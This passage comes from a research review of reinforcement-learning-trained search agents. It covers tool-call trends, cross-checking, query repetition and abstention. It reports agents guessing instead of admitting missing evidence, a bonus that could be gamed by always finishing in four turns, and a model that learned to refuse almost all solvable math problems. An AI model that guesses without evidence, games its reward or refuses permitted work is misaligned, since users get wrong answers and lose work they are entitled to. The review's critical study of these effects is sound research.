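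In SciLENS, the agent first learned to use its tools from about 20,000 example trajectories, then began reinforcement learning at around 48 tool calls per trajectory. The number of calls dipped briefly, rose to a peak of nearly 58, and then settled near 53. The reward climbed steeply at first and leveled off near 80.

Zheng, Su and colleagues attribute the early fall in calls to the agent cutting redundant ones to avoid formatting penalties and be more efficient. Their reward doesn't penalize the number of calls, so it is unclear why the agent would become more efficient, but the formatting explanation makes sense. If each call had a 1% chance of a formatting error, and any error lost the format score, a trajectory with 48 calls would be free of errors 62% of the time, and one with 40 calls 67% of the time. Making fewer calls would therefore raise the average format score until the agent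 learned to format them reliably, after which this advantage would fade.

SciLENS attributes the later rise in calls to longer research to meet the reward's requirements for evidence. A model judge scored each attempt on its planning and on how well its claims were grounded in sources, as well as on its answer, so the study is weak evidence of what a pure outcome reward would do. Training without the grounding criteria lowered the score on the factual test from 0.759 to 0.732, which suggests that the criteria helped. But this comparison covers only final scores, so it doesn't show whether the number of calls would have grown without those criteria.

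### Decline: pruning or giving up

SciLENS's calls fell from 58 to 53 at the end of training, the clearest case of growth followed by decline. Zheng, Su and colleagues interpret the fall as the agent refining its methods. If they are right, the agent should find as much evidence with fewer calls. But it could also have begun stopping too soon on some questions while improving on others.

Other agents' trajectories get shorter from the start of training. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent whose response length decreased steadily during reinforcement learning as its reward rose. On questions it answered correctly, the average number of tool-call rounds fell from 28.09 to 24.01 on a Chinese version of BrowseComp and from 40.03 to 37.12 on the English one, while its scores rose by 2.19 and 1.56 percentage points, respectively. The averages before and after training cover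 slightly different sets of questions, because the trained agent solved more of them. But the newly solved questions are probably hard ones that need many calls, which would tend to raise the average, so the decrease looks like real savings. This agent had learned long trajectories from examples, so it had more to cut than a small model that starts out barely searching.

The steepest declines come from agents that work with images. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), the average number of tool calls per question fell from about 0.63 to between 0.10 and 0.12 by steps 250 to 300. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) reports that response length dropped rapidly early in training while accuracy rose from about 0.60 to 0.70. Both papers present the change as the agent dropping unnecessary tool use, and *AdaTooler-V* notes that many of its images were simple enough for the model to answer without tools. This may not carry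 over to search, because a model can often look at the original image again without a tool but cannot recall a fact it never learned.

A falling count can also mean that the agent has lost a useful habit. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two versions of a 7B vision model that received different supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of questions on which each version called a tool.

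| Training step | Model called "High" | Model called "LF25" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.80% | 58.48% |
| 8 | 12.34% | 36.02% |
| 16 | 6.29% | 2.89% |
| 24 | 4.92% | 7.11% |
| 32 | 2.11% | 5.20% |
| 48 | 0.20% | 8.79% |
| 64 | 0.12% | 19.10% |

The two models started almost level, and both had nearly stopped using tools by step 16. Tool use then partly recovered in one of them. After 64 steps, that model scored 69.35% across five benchmarks, compared with 66.13% for the model whose tool use did not recover. Because the models had different training beforehand, the gap in accuracy may not come from tool use. Nobody could have predicted the recovery from the first 32 steps, and runs stopped at that point would have shown only a collapse in both models.

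### Fewer kinds of command

The number of calls also doesn't show how the agent's use of them changes. CodeScout's agents searched code through an ordinary Unix terminal. Sutawika and colleagues extracted the commands from every tenth training step and plotted the relative use of the eight most common. The 14B model began with a range of commands, including `grep`, `find`, `wc` and `cat`. After about 200 of its 300 training steps, it relied almost entirely on `rg`, which searches the text of all files in a directory, and `sed`, which can print selected lines. The 4B model, trained for 200 steps, also came to use fewer commands but kept about five.

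Both models improved even as their commands became less varied. On 500 software issues from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, the 14B model's F1 for naming the right functions rose from 16.08% to 40.32%, and the 4B model's from 13.27% to 36.78%. Much of the lost variety was probably redundant, since `rg` can replace `grep` and `sed` can replace `cat`. Sutawika and colleagues conclude that an agent could manage with a small set of commands, which would also make it easier to secure.

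Training can narrow an agent's habits even when the alternatives are equally good. A command that happens to appear in more successful attempts becomes more likely, so it appears in more of the next batch and gets more chances to be reinforced. CodeScout's training had neither a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting habits nor a bonus for variety. The 2021 reinforcement learning agent of Adolphs and colleagues narrowed similarly, which may have hurt its performance, since their imitation agent did better. The equivalent in a web search agent would be less variety in how it words its queries, which could happen without changing the average number of calls.

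A plot of turns over training would not show whether CodeScout's 14B model had learned to match its searching to each issue, because its reward favored a fixed number of turns. In early runs, the reward collapsed to near zero because the model often used up its steps without submitting an answer. Sutawika and colleagues then added a bonus of 1 for finishing in exactly four turns, the maximum allowed, to a main reward that could reach 3. An agent could earn this bonus by finishing in four turns on every issue, whether or not the issue needed that many.

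### What an average can hide

A few long trajectories alone can raise the average. If 100 trajectories contain two calls each and five of them grow to ten calls, the average rises 20%, from 2 to 2.4, although the other 95 have not changed.

The extra calls may also achieve nothing. Search-R1's curve counts "valid" searches, meaning those the program could recognize and run, so duplicate queries count too. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), an agent that answers questions about images increased its use of only one tool. With what the paper calls a goal-only reward, image searches climbed toward four per trajectory, but they stayed near 0.5 when training also supervised the information each call obtained. Use of the zoom tool settled at the same level in every run.

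A higher number of tool calls doesn't imply a higher chance of success. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) grouped a fully trained agent's trajectories on four browsing benchmarks by their number of tool calls. Accuracy was generally lower for longer trajectories, and averaged 17.5% for those with more than 40 calls. This doesn't show that searching hurts accuracy, because hard questions take more calls and are also more often answered wrongly. But an agent's average number of calls could rise just because it makes more calls on questions it still gets wrong.

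Each published curve generally comes from one run, and the authors choose which run to plot. Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell whether a small dip or a late decline would happen again with a different random seed. Failed runs are informative, as the collapses in CodeScout and in Search-R1's GRPO training show, but teams have less reason to publish them. The curves also depend on the training environment, so the same model may learn to make a different number of calls with another search engine.

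### What a log should record

A more useful log would count distinct queries separately from all queries, and record how many new relevant documents each call brings up. If $D_k$ is the set of relevant documents that the agent has found after $k$ calls, the contribution of call $k$ is

$$g_k=|D_k|-|D_{k-1}|$$

and the average over a trajectory of $n$ calls is $|D_n|/n$. Suppose an agent finds two relevant documents in two calls early in training, and later finds the same two in five calls, of which two are duplicates. The usual curve shows growth from two calls to five. The number of distinct queries grows only from two to three, and the yield per call falls from 1 to 0.4. SARL's log, which shows distinct queries and the share of relevant documents both rising, comes closer to this than a simple count does.

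These measures take more work than counting calls because someone has to decide which documents are relevant. *Making Every Tool Call Count* reduces the work by labeling a sample of 300 trajectories per model. It gives each call one of five labels: redundant, off-goal, made with the wrong tool, returning evidence that the agent did not use, or necessary and used. Labeling trajectories from several training steps in this way would show which kind of call became more common.

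The log should also split all these figures by whether the final answer was correct, though the split can mislead if questions move between groups. For example, an agent might answer its easy questions correctly with two calls each and fail on two hard ones after six and ten calls, so the average is 2 calls for correct answers and 8 for wrong ones. If it later gets the six-call question right while making the same number of calls as before on every question, the average for correct answers rises above 2 and the average for wrong ones rises to 10. Testing each saved version of the model on the same questions, and comparing the results question by question, avoids this problem.

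## Case studies and session logs: cross-checking and rephrased queries

An agent that sends five queries instead of two may be checking its answer, rewording a failed query, or just repeating itself. Telling these apart requires reading the queries in order. Some researchers have done this for a handful of complete trajectories, and others have used automatic labels to do it for hundreds of thousands of queries.

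### The cases behind the claim

The claim that agents learn to cross-check through reinforcement learning comes from DeepResearcher, the 7B agent that trained on the live web. Zheng and colleagues list cross-checking among its "emergent" behaviors and illustrate it with one trajectory. The agent finds the correct answer with its first tool call, but keeps searching to verify it before answering. In another trajectory, the agent makes a plan, adjusts it along the way and merges some of the steps. In a third, the results don't quite fit the question, so the agent refines its next query. (The only other case is an abstention.)

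These examples establish that the trained agent sometimes behaves this way, but not how often. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 3,197 questions. If it cross-checked on only one question in a thousand, the chance of at least one example among that many trajectories would be

$$1-0.999^{3197}\approx0.96$$

so anyone looking for a good illustration would almost certainly find one.

Zheng and colleagues also write that this caution makes the agent's answers more reliable. Their example can't show that, because the first answer was already right and further searching could at best leave it unchanged.

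The cases also lack a comparison with the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zheng and colleagues conclude that planning can emerge without supervised training on explicit plans. Their training included none, but the model's developer had already instruction-tuned it, which may have taught it to plan and double-check.

### A paper that reports the opposite

*WebSeer* (He, Yang et al., 2026), a conference paper on OpenReview, claims that existing search agents "neither actively cross-verify information nor autonomously rewrite queries" when they are uncertain. The evidence consists of case studies and counts of tool calls.

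In one case, agents must find which hand each of the first five picks in the 1998 baseball draft batted with. The comparison agent, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without any search training, gives up on one player, Jeff Austin, after a single search that wrongly describes him as a catcher. WebSeer's trained 14B agent also fails to find the fact at first, but it then reformulates its query by adding "1998 MLB draft", which leads it to the right page. The comparison agent's failure is not evidence about search-trained agents like Search-R1 or DeepResearcher.

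On HotpotQA, the 14B model averaged 3.57 tool calls per question at the start of training, 13.43 after supervised training on example trajectories, and 7.91 after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 62.89% to 68.75% and then to 70.90%. He and colleagues suggest that training reinforced repeated tool use because it helps with verification, but the counts don't show whether a call was a check or another attempt to find the same fact.

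WebSeer's checking also came from its example trajectories, not from reinforcement learning. To build them, He et al. had a large model answer a question, then separately prompted the same model to verify the answer with tools. They added the verification to the trajectory only if its verdict was right. The trained agent reproduces this pattern so closely that it ended one check with "Final answer: Correct", which is the verifier's wording and makes little sense as a reply to the question.

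Their appendix also contains two trajectories from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any of this training, and both include an attempt at verification. When asked about the profession of Ansel Elgort's character in *Baby Driver*, the model found "getaway driver" with a search and then tried to confirm it on the film database IMDb. The page failed to load, and the model answered anyway. Its instructions allowed repeated searches and required it to take all facts from its tools, but didn't require it to verify an answer.

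DeepResearcher started from this same model. The example contradicts the claim that agents never verify unprompted. It also weakens the case that reinforcement learning produced DeepResearcher's cross-checking, because the base model evidently already cross-checked at least sometimes, though the two setups used different prompts and tools.

### What a count of cross-checking needs

Counting cross-checks could settle the disagreement, but only if the term is clearly defined. A step should count as a cross-check if the agent already has a candidate answer, runs a query to test it, and gets the result from a different source.

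Requiring a candidate answer before counting a search as verification excludes the ordinary steps of a multi-step question. An agent that learns who directed a film and then searches for the director's nationality has no candidate answer to check yet. Deciding whether a query tests the candidate can be harder. In the fragrance example from Search-R1, the agent had already found McComb, Mississippi, when it searched for McComb's location. That query could confirm that the town is in Mississippi, but not that Britney Spears was born there.

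The requirement for a different source matters because agents often write that they are verifying when they are only rereading. In a case that He and colleagues present as a model of cross-validation, WebSeer's agent identifies a German tank as the Panther and writes, "Wait, I need to verify the answer." It then repeats its first query word for word, gets the same results, and consults the same Wikipedia article again before opening a second one, about a tank destroyer built on the Panther's chassis. Counting uses of the word "verify" would include the duplicate query, whereas requiring a different source would leave only the second article, or nothing if the source had to be a different website.

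Another trajectory includes both useless and useful checks. A 7B model trained on WebSeer's examples proposes that a football trophy is wooden and writes that it will verify this. It then sends nearly the same query as before and repeats it word for word. After rewording the query twice, it finds a university athletics site that calls the trophy wooden.

Even a different website may not provide independent evidence, since its claims may be copied from another page. *EchoSpec* (2026) calls such repeated claims echoes, and reports that base agents rarely search past the echoes in their first set of results. When there were eight echoes, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct deferred to them 63% of the time. An agent that searched for its candidate answer by name might find many more pages repeating the claim, but not the evidence for it.

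A fair comparison also measures the share of candidate answers that the agent checks, on the same questions, before and after training. Suppose an agent finds a candidate on 50% of its questions before training and 80% afterwards, and checks one candidate in five both times. The share of trajectories with a cross-check rises from 10% to 16%, even though the agent is no more likely to check a candidate it finds.

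### The nearest thing to a before-and-after count

In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) used a language model to judge whether a trajectory contained each of four behaviors. Two of these are close to cross-checking and rephrasing queries. They define "information verification" as validating results across several sources and citing evidence in the reasoning, and "adaptive search" as changing strategy in response to earlier results.

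They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO and an outcome reward. They report that models trained this way from the start do not develop the four behaviors, whereas supervised training on suitable examples makes the behaviors much more frequent. This is evidence that the behaviors do not emerge spontaneously, at least in models much smaller than DeepResearcher.

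However, their label covers more than cross-checking. On multi-step questions, the judge found verification in 93.0% of a sample of trajectories from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger Google model. Those trajectories averaged 2.5 steps, including the final answer. An agent needs at least three steps to find a candidate with one search, test it with another and then answer. Given the average, at most 75% of the trajectories could have had three or more steps, and only if all the others answered without searching. Many of the "verifications" must therefore have been something else, perhaps just citing a result.

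The same data suggest that verification may be more common in correct trajectories than in wrong ones. On web tasks, the judge found it in 85.7% of Gemini's correct trajectories and in 71.7% of a random sample, of which 40% were correct. If the two sets are representative, the rate among wrong trajectories was about 62%. But an agent that found nothing useful had little evidence to cite, so the definition of verification would produce some of this gap.

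*EchoSpec* describes first teaching verification with examples, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen behavior a model never produces. The *Baby Driver* trajectory suggests that a 7B model sometimes attempts verification. If so, training could strengthen this behavior if it was rewarded often enough.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted cross-checks that meet all three conditions in the same agent before and after reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether training creates this behavior, makes it more common, or leaves it unchanged.

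### Changed, duplicate and repeated queries

Rephrasing is easier to count than cross-checking because a program can compare two queries without knowing whether the agent had an answer in mind. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded every query from three agents trained by reinforcement learning: the 3B and 7B versions of Search-R1, and AutoRefine, a 3B agent that summarizes the useful parts of each result before going on. The agents' questions, about 205,000 in total, came from HotpotQA, users of the search engine Bing, and a collection of open-ended research questions.

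Their coding scheme compares the wording of each query with the queries before it. Imagine an agent that sends these three:

1. "Alder Hall architect"
2. "who designed Alder Hall"
3. "Alder Hall architect"

The second query counts as *changed* because it is neither a longer nor a shorter version of the first. The third is a *duplicate*, which in this scheme means an exact copy of a query from before the previous one. If the agent had sent "who designed Alder Hall" twice in a row, the copy would be a *repeat*. The remaining labels are for queries that add words to the previous query or remove words from it.

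After sending a query, the agents most often stopped, changed the query or went back to an older one. The 7B agent added or removed words only in the early rounds, and immediate repeats appeared from the third round onward. In between, it tended to alternate between changing its query and returning to an old one. Pezzuti and colleagues describe this as trial and error, in which the agent falls back on an old query when a new one fails.

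The agents returned to old queries less often on HotpotQA, which was part of their training, than on the unfamiliar question sets. Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that the learned ways of rewording queries may generalize poorly. The difference could also come from the questions, since a short factual question from Bing may include only one thing to look up, while a HotpotQA question mentions or implies several, so an agent that fails with one can try another.

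On the open-ended questions, 5% of the agents' queries within a session were exact repetitions, compared with 12% for people. But queries from the same question had a word overlap of 83% (shared words divided by distinct words across both queries), compared with 35% on HotpotQA. Many of the queries that weren't exact repetitions may therefore have differed very little.

Some of the worst loops may be unrelated to what the reward favored. The longest 7B trajectory ran to 85 rounds, while Search-R1's published training setup ended every attempt after four actions. If these versions trained under the same limit, they never received a reward for anything after the fourth round. The 3B version sent fewer than 300 queries for 7,405 HotpotQA questions, whereas Lin and colleagues' 3B agent, trained by the same method, searched on nearly every question. The difference may come from that version of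 the model or from the program that recorded its activity.

Pezzuti and colleagues also tried a second search setup, which used a stronger model to reorder the results, and found almost identical patterns. They conclude that the agent's size and training influence its habits more than retrieval quality does. They may be right, but both setups drew their results from the same keyword search, so the test was narrow.

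The comparison left out the base models, so the data show how these trained agents search but not what training changed. *OpenFC* (2026) includes a before-and-after comparison for an agent that searches for evidence to check factual claims. Exact repetition of queries fell from 8.27% at the end of supervised training to 0.19% at the end of reinforcement learning, and repetition in meaning fell from 11.24% to 3.33%. The final agent also searched less on average, so it had fewer chances to repeat itself, but this probably doesn't explain why exact repeats almost disappeared.

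This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can change how an agent rewords its queries. The benefit was small, however, with a measure of information gained from searching rising from 13.68% to 14.67%. The result also depends on the training recipe, since Wang and colleagues' 3B agent still had search faults in nearly a quarter of its trajectories after training on a plain outcome reward.

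### Fourteen million search requests

The largest log comes from DeepResearchGym, a public search service for research agents that answers queries from fixed collections of web pages. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies 14.44 million requests that the service received between June and December 2025 and groups them into 3.97 million sessions. Nearly half of the sessions contained a single query.

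GPT-5-nano compared each query in a sample of the longer sessions with the one before it and chose one of four labels. *Specialization* narrows the query, and *generalization* broadens it. *Exploration* moves to another aspect of the topic, and *repetition* makes the same request in the same or different words. A second language model agreed with 95.15% of the labels on a test sample.

In the Alder Hall session, both follow-up queries would count as repetition, because all three queries were meant to find out who the architect was. The same query can therefore get different labels under the two schemes. The table shows each scheme's probable label for various queries sent right after "Alder Hall architect".

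| Next query | Label by wording | Label by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Alder Hall architect birth year" | words added | specialization |
| "Alder Hall" | words removed | generalization |
| "Alder Hall opening date" | changed | exploration |
| "who designed Alder Hall" | changed | repetition |
| "Alder Hall architect" | repeat | repetition |

Ning and colleagues also measured whether agents pick up new search terms from earlier results. If $N$ is the set of words that are in the new query but not in the previous one, leaving out common words such as "the", and $C$ is the set of words in the earlier results, the share of new terms that can be traced is

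$$\frac{|N\cap C|}{|N|}$$

Suppose the first query is again "Alder Hall architect", and the results name Jane Moreau and mention her studies in Lyon. The agent next searches for "Jane Moreau birthplace". Two of the three new words appear in the first results, so the share is 2/3. The second results contain "born" but not "Lyon", and the agent then searches for "Jane Moreau born Lyon". Of the two new words in this query, only "born" appears in the second results, so the share is 1/2. Including the first results, which contain "Lyon", raises the share to 1.

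The figures for the four kinds of move were:

| Move | Share of moves | Documents shared with previous results | New terms found in any earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization | 21.76% | 22.58% | 78.35% |
| Generalization | 9.02% | 23.47% | 52.95% |
| Exploration | 37.07% | 7.35% | 69.59% |
| Repetition | 32.15% | 78.23% | 20.92% |

In nearly a third of moves, agents asked for the same thing again, and they mostly got back the same documents. They seldom broadened a query, and when they did, they narrowed it again on the next move almost half the time. When agents were looking for a simple fact, repetition reached 42.68% of moves by the ninth step, compared with 33.69% over all steps. Agents may get stuck as a session goes on, or sessions with easy answers may have ended by then, leaving those in which the agent was repeating itself all along.

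On average, 54.35% of new terms appeared in some earlier result, and 48.54% appeared in the latest one. Queries with no new terms, including exact copies, count as zero, so the average understates how often agents take terms from earlier results when they do change a query. Without repeated queries, the average would be about 70%.

However, the agent may have taken a traced term from memory or from the user's question, which the log doesn't contain, rather than from the results. Long web pages about a topic also include many of the words anyone would use to search for it. A useful baseline would be the share of terms that appear in the results of an unrelated session on the same topic.

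Ning and colleagues reconstructed the sessions by grouping queries that came from the same internet address, were close in meaning and arrived within ten minutes of each other. Some agents send several queries at once, so a query that arrived second may not be a response to the first. Reinforcement learning with GRPO samples several attempts at each question, so a laboratory that trained an agent through this service would send many similar queries from one address. The grouping could merge these into a single session that looks like one agent stuck in a loop. Ning and colleagues removed extreme bursts of repetition, but smaller ones could remain.

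The log doesn't record which models sent the queries, how they were instructed or trained, or whether they answered correctly. Agents trained by reinforcement learning may account for much of the traffic or very little. Agents could be repeating queries because training rewarded it, because the base model already did it, or because a developer's script retries every failed search.

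## Tests of whether agents admit missing evidence

An agent whose searches keep failing can repeat itself, guess, or abstain by declining to answer and saying that it did not find the evidence. Zheng and colleagues show one trajectory in which DeepResearcher, their 7B agent, abstains after searching and browsing without success. They call this honesty and list it among the behaviors that emerged from reinforcement learning. They note that current question-answering metrics ignore it. Their training reward ignores it too, so it is hard to see how training could have taught the agent to abstain.

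### Why the reward favored guessing

DeepResearcher's reward was −1 for an attempt in the wrong format and the answer's F1 score otherwise. "I don't know" shares no words with nearly all reference answers, so in the correct format it almost always scores 0. As with exact match, a correctly formatted guess can't score below 0, but with F1 it can score above 0 even when it is wrong. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the guess "Jackson, Mississippi" matches one of the two words and scores 0.5.

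If all the attempts in a GRPO group are correctly formatted, training makes an abstention less likely whenever another attempt earns even partial credit. An abstention can score higher than a badly formatted attempt, but so can any wrong guess.

The agent may therefore have kept a behavior from its instruction-tuned starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often the model abstains before and after training.

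### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the agent's answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p-L(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 0 only when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L=1$, the agent should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With $L=3$, it needs to be at least 75% sure. With $L=0$, as in the usual outcome reward, the agent should always answer, however poor its evidence.

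The confidence threshold for answering depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the rewards. If a correct answer earns $c$, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $w$, the threshold is $(a-w)/(c-w)$. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 therefore give the same threshold as 1, 0 and −1.

### Abstention before and after search training

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is also DeepResearcher's starting model, before and after ReSearch trained it to give correct answers. Both versions attempted 80 multi-step questions with search, under a prompt that told them to write "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve the question.

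| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 41.25% | 51.25% |
| "I don't know" | 18.75% | 3.65% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 50.76% | 53.24% |

After training, the number of abstentions fell from 15 to 3, while correct answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong answers from 32 to 36. Part of the fall in abstentions could reflect the agent's improvement, which left it fewer questions to abstain from. But among the questions it did not answer correctly, the share it abstained on fell from 32% to 8%, so it had also become more likely to guess.

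Liu and colleagues conclude that the reward damaged the model's awareness of its limits. But the trained agent gave eight more correct answers and four more wrong ones, which is an improvement unless the harm of a wrong answer is more than twice the benefit of a correct one.

How often a model admits it doesn't know also depends on the prompt. On the full test sets, the untrained model never wrote "I don't know" unless the prompt invited it to. With the invitation, it abstained on about 15% of HotpotQA questions. A fair test of DeepResearcher would have to use the same prompt before and after training.

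Liu and colleagues logged how often a 14B agent abstained during training. The abstention rate fell from 20% to 5% in the first 60 steps, while the reward for correctness rose from 0.3 to 0.5. The decline probably stopped there because a bonus for abstaining took effect whenever the rate dropped below 5%.

### Rewards with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward for abstaining and measured the effect. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on factual questions from the CRAG dataset. In the experiments described here, the prompt already contained retrieved documents. The models didn't search, so the results bear on how they judge the evidence they are given, but not on when they would stop looking for more.

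A correct answer always earned 1 and a wrong answer earned −1. The table shows the Llama model's results on CRAG for four abstention rewards, with the threshold each implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

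Abstentions increase with the threshold, as the formula predicts. The mix of right and wrong answers that the model gives up also changes. Between the first two rows, correct answers fall by 2.6 points and wrong ones by 12.6, so only about 17% of the lost answers were right. Between the last two rows, 63% were. Each figure lies between the thresholds of its two rows, as the formula implies. The middle step fits less well, since about 13% of the lost answers were right and the formula implies at least 25%, but each row comes from a separate training run.

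Averaged over four question sets, the Qwen model answered 47.9% of questions correctly and 50.1% wrongly when trained with a reward of −1 for abstaining. With a reward of 0, it answered 37.6% correctly and 14.6% wrongly. Correct answers fell by 10.3 points and wrong ones by 35.5, which is an improvement if avoiding a wrong answer matters at least 0.29 times as much as getting a right one. But the model's accuracy was then 1 point below the untrained model's 38.6%, so the training would look useless if judged by accuracy alone.

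### When abstaining becomes a shortcut

A similar reward can work much worse for a search agent. When Liu and colleagues gave a 3B agent 0.5 for every abstention, it abstained on 53.1% of questions and answered only 30.6% correctly, compared with 45.1% for an agent trained on correctness alone. The threshold for abstaining was about 0.5, the same as in Wei and colleagues' main experiment.

The models' accuracy before training may explain the difference. The 3B model initially answered fewer than 30% of its questions correctly, so abstaining earned more reward on most of them. An agent that learns this early stops trying to answer and produces few successful searches to learn from. Wei and colleagues' models were given documents and began at about 49% accuracy on CRAG, close to the threshold.

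Liu and colleagues' method, BAPO, gives the 0.5 bonus for abstaining only when none of the eight attempts at a question is correct. If the other seven attempts all give an answer, and each is right with probability $p$, an abstention receives $0.5(1-p)^7$ on average. Answering is better once $p$ exceeds about 0.15, a much lower threshold than 0.5. BAPO also withholds most of the bonus until accuracy stops improving, and after that withholds it on questions where the attempts still produce many different answers.

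| Reward for the 3B agent | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 45.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 53.1% |
| 0.5 only if no attempt is correct | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| The same, with the bonus held back (BAPO) | 44.8% | 16.8% |

Holding the bonus back recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, which supports the idea that early abstention was the problem. The 7B BAPO agent still declined some questions that a similar model could answer. An agent trained only on correctness failed 76.7% of the declined questions in five attempts, but answered the rest correctly at least once.

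An agent that recognizes a gap in the evidence won't necessarily abstain, because methods such as SARL (Lee and colleagues) reward recognizing the gap only for its effect on whether the answer is correct.

### Unanswerable questions and missing documents

Every question Liu and colleagues used had an answer. Researchers either ask unanswerable questions or delete the documents that contain the answer to test what agents do when there is nothing to find.

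*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones are about the future, rest on a false assumption (such as that tigers lay eggs), or leave out a necessary detail, such as whether "What is the capital of Georgia?" refers to the country or the US state. Nine models, from 3B open models to OpenAI's o4-mini, answered the questions with and without a search tool.

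With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models abstained on an average of 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. The experiment gave the same models a search tool without training them to use it, so it can't show how reinforcement learning on search would change these rates.

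The retrieved text made a larger difference. Xie and colleagues grouped the unanswerable questions by what the search results suggested. Across six models, abstention was 16% to 20% when all the results seemed to support an answer and 89% to 99% when they all indicated that none existed. The two groups of questions may have differed in other ways. When the researchers added to the search collection ten documents per question saying there was no answer, abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search engine seldom ranked those documents highly.

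A prompt that described abstention as a valid response raised the rate further, to 60.2%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Some of the failures must therefore have occurred because the model had not been told it could abstain.

A model can recognize many of these questions as unanswerable before it searches. Deleting the evidence for an ordinary question removes that clue, but the deletion must be thorough because the answer often appears in several places. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) kept a question only if a keyword search originally found an article with the answer and, after the gold articles were deleted, none of the next 50 passages contained it. This left 257 usable questions from NQ and 783 from HotpotQA, of which the test used 300. During the test, a filter also removed any passage containing a known variant of the answer. A check of all 266,969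 passages that the seven agents saw after the deletion found none with the answer.

*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested agents on 400 questions from each of three datasets after removing the supporting passages. It counted correct answers separately, since an agent may still remember the answer. A baseline agent refused to answer 76.7% of the time and gave an unsupported wrong answer 12.8% of the time. An agent that searched with explicit logical conditions refused 82.8% of the time and gave a wrong answer 8.3% of the time. Both answered correctly in roughly one case in ten. The paper suggests that a failed search under exact conditions is a clearer sign that the evidence is absent, whereas the baseline's search could return loosely related passages. The test compared search tools and did not measure the effect of training.

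A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions means little unless the agent also answers the answerable ones. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), two systems were asked questions about a document, and neither invented an answer to the five that the document couldn't settle. One of them also abstained on 8 of the 46 answerable questions, while the other abstained on none. Five questions are too few to rank the systems, but a test without answerable questions would not have shown this difference.

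### Silence and stock phrases

A trajectory can also end without an answer for reasons unrelated to the agent's judgment. *MuninAI* (2026), on a research assistant that groups can host themselves, describes a test with 100 references to papers that either didn't exist or weren't in the collection. The model made ten tool calls on average and then ended its turn without a final message, so it neither invented a citation nor admitted that the paper was missing, and the scoring program had no text to classify.

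An agent that reaches its context limit may also stop without an answer, and if the surrounding program then fills in a fixed phrase, the output can look like an admission. The "No answer found" in outputs of the agent Tongyi DeepResearch may be such a phrase, so it needs checking. A count of learned abstentions should include only statements the model itself wrote while it could still have searched, and should list other endings separately.

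### Refusals in mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran a larger before-and-after experiment in mathematics, using models without a search tool. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, they trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Before and after training, they tested the models on problems with missing or contradictory information, telling them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the problems in one such set before training and 8% after. The other three models also declined less often after training.

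Shi and colleagues restored the behavior by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The trained model then refused 85% of the problems in the same set. Its accuracy on the GSM8K set of grade-school problems was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. On the harder MATH-500 set, accuracy was 72% after either kind of training.

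With this mixture, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance that a problem is unanswerable exceeds the agent's chance of solving it. Ordinary training includes no unanswerable problems, so refusing is never rewarded.

The training to refuse seemed to carry over to unanswerable factual questions. The model refused 99% of them, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But Shi and colleagues didn't test it on answerable factual questions, so it may have been refusing nearly everything outside mathematics. Wei and colleagues found that refusal spread in the opposite direction, from factual questions to mathematics. A Llama model that learned from supervised examples to say "I don't know" to factual questions also refused 91.3% of GSM8K math problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

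### The case for persistence

Agents that rarely abstain may have learned this from their training questions. DeepResearcher and ReSearch were trained on questions with known answers, so declining to answer was always an error. On BrowseComp, an agent that gave up after a few failed searches would miss many answers that exist.

The difficulty is what such an agent learns to conclude from a failed search. Suppose a share $u$ of questions have no answer in the collection, and each search finds an existing answer with probability $f$, independently of the others. After $k$ failures, the probability that there is nothing to find is

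$$\frac{u}{u+(1-u)(1-f)^k}$$

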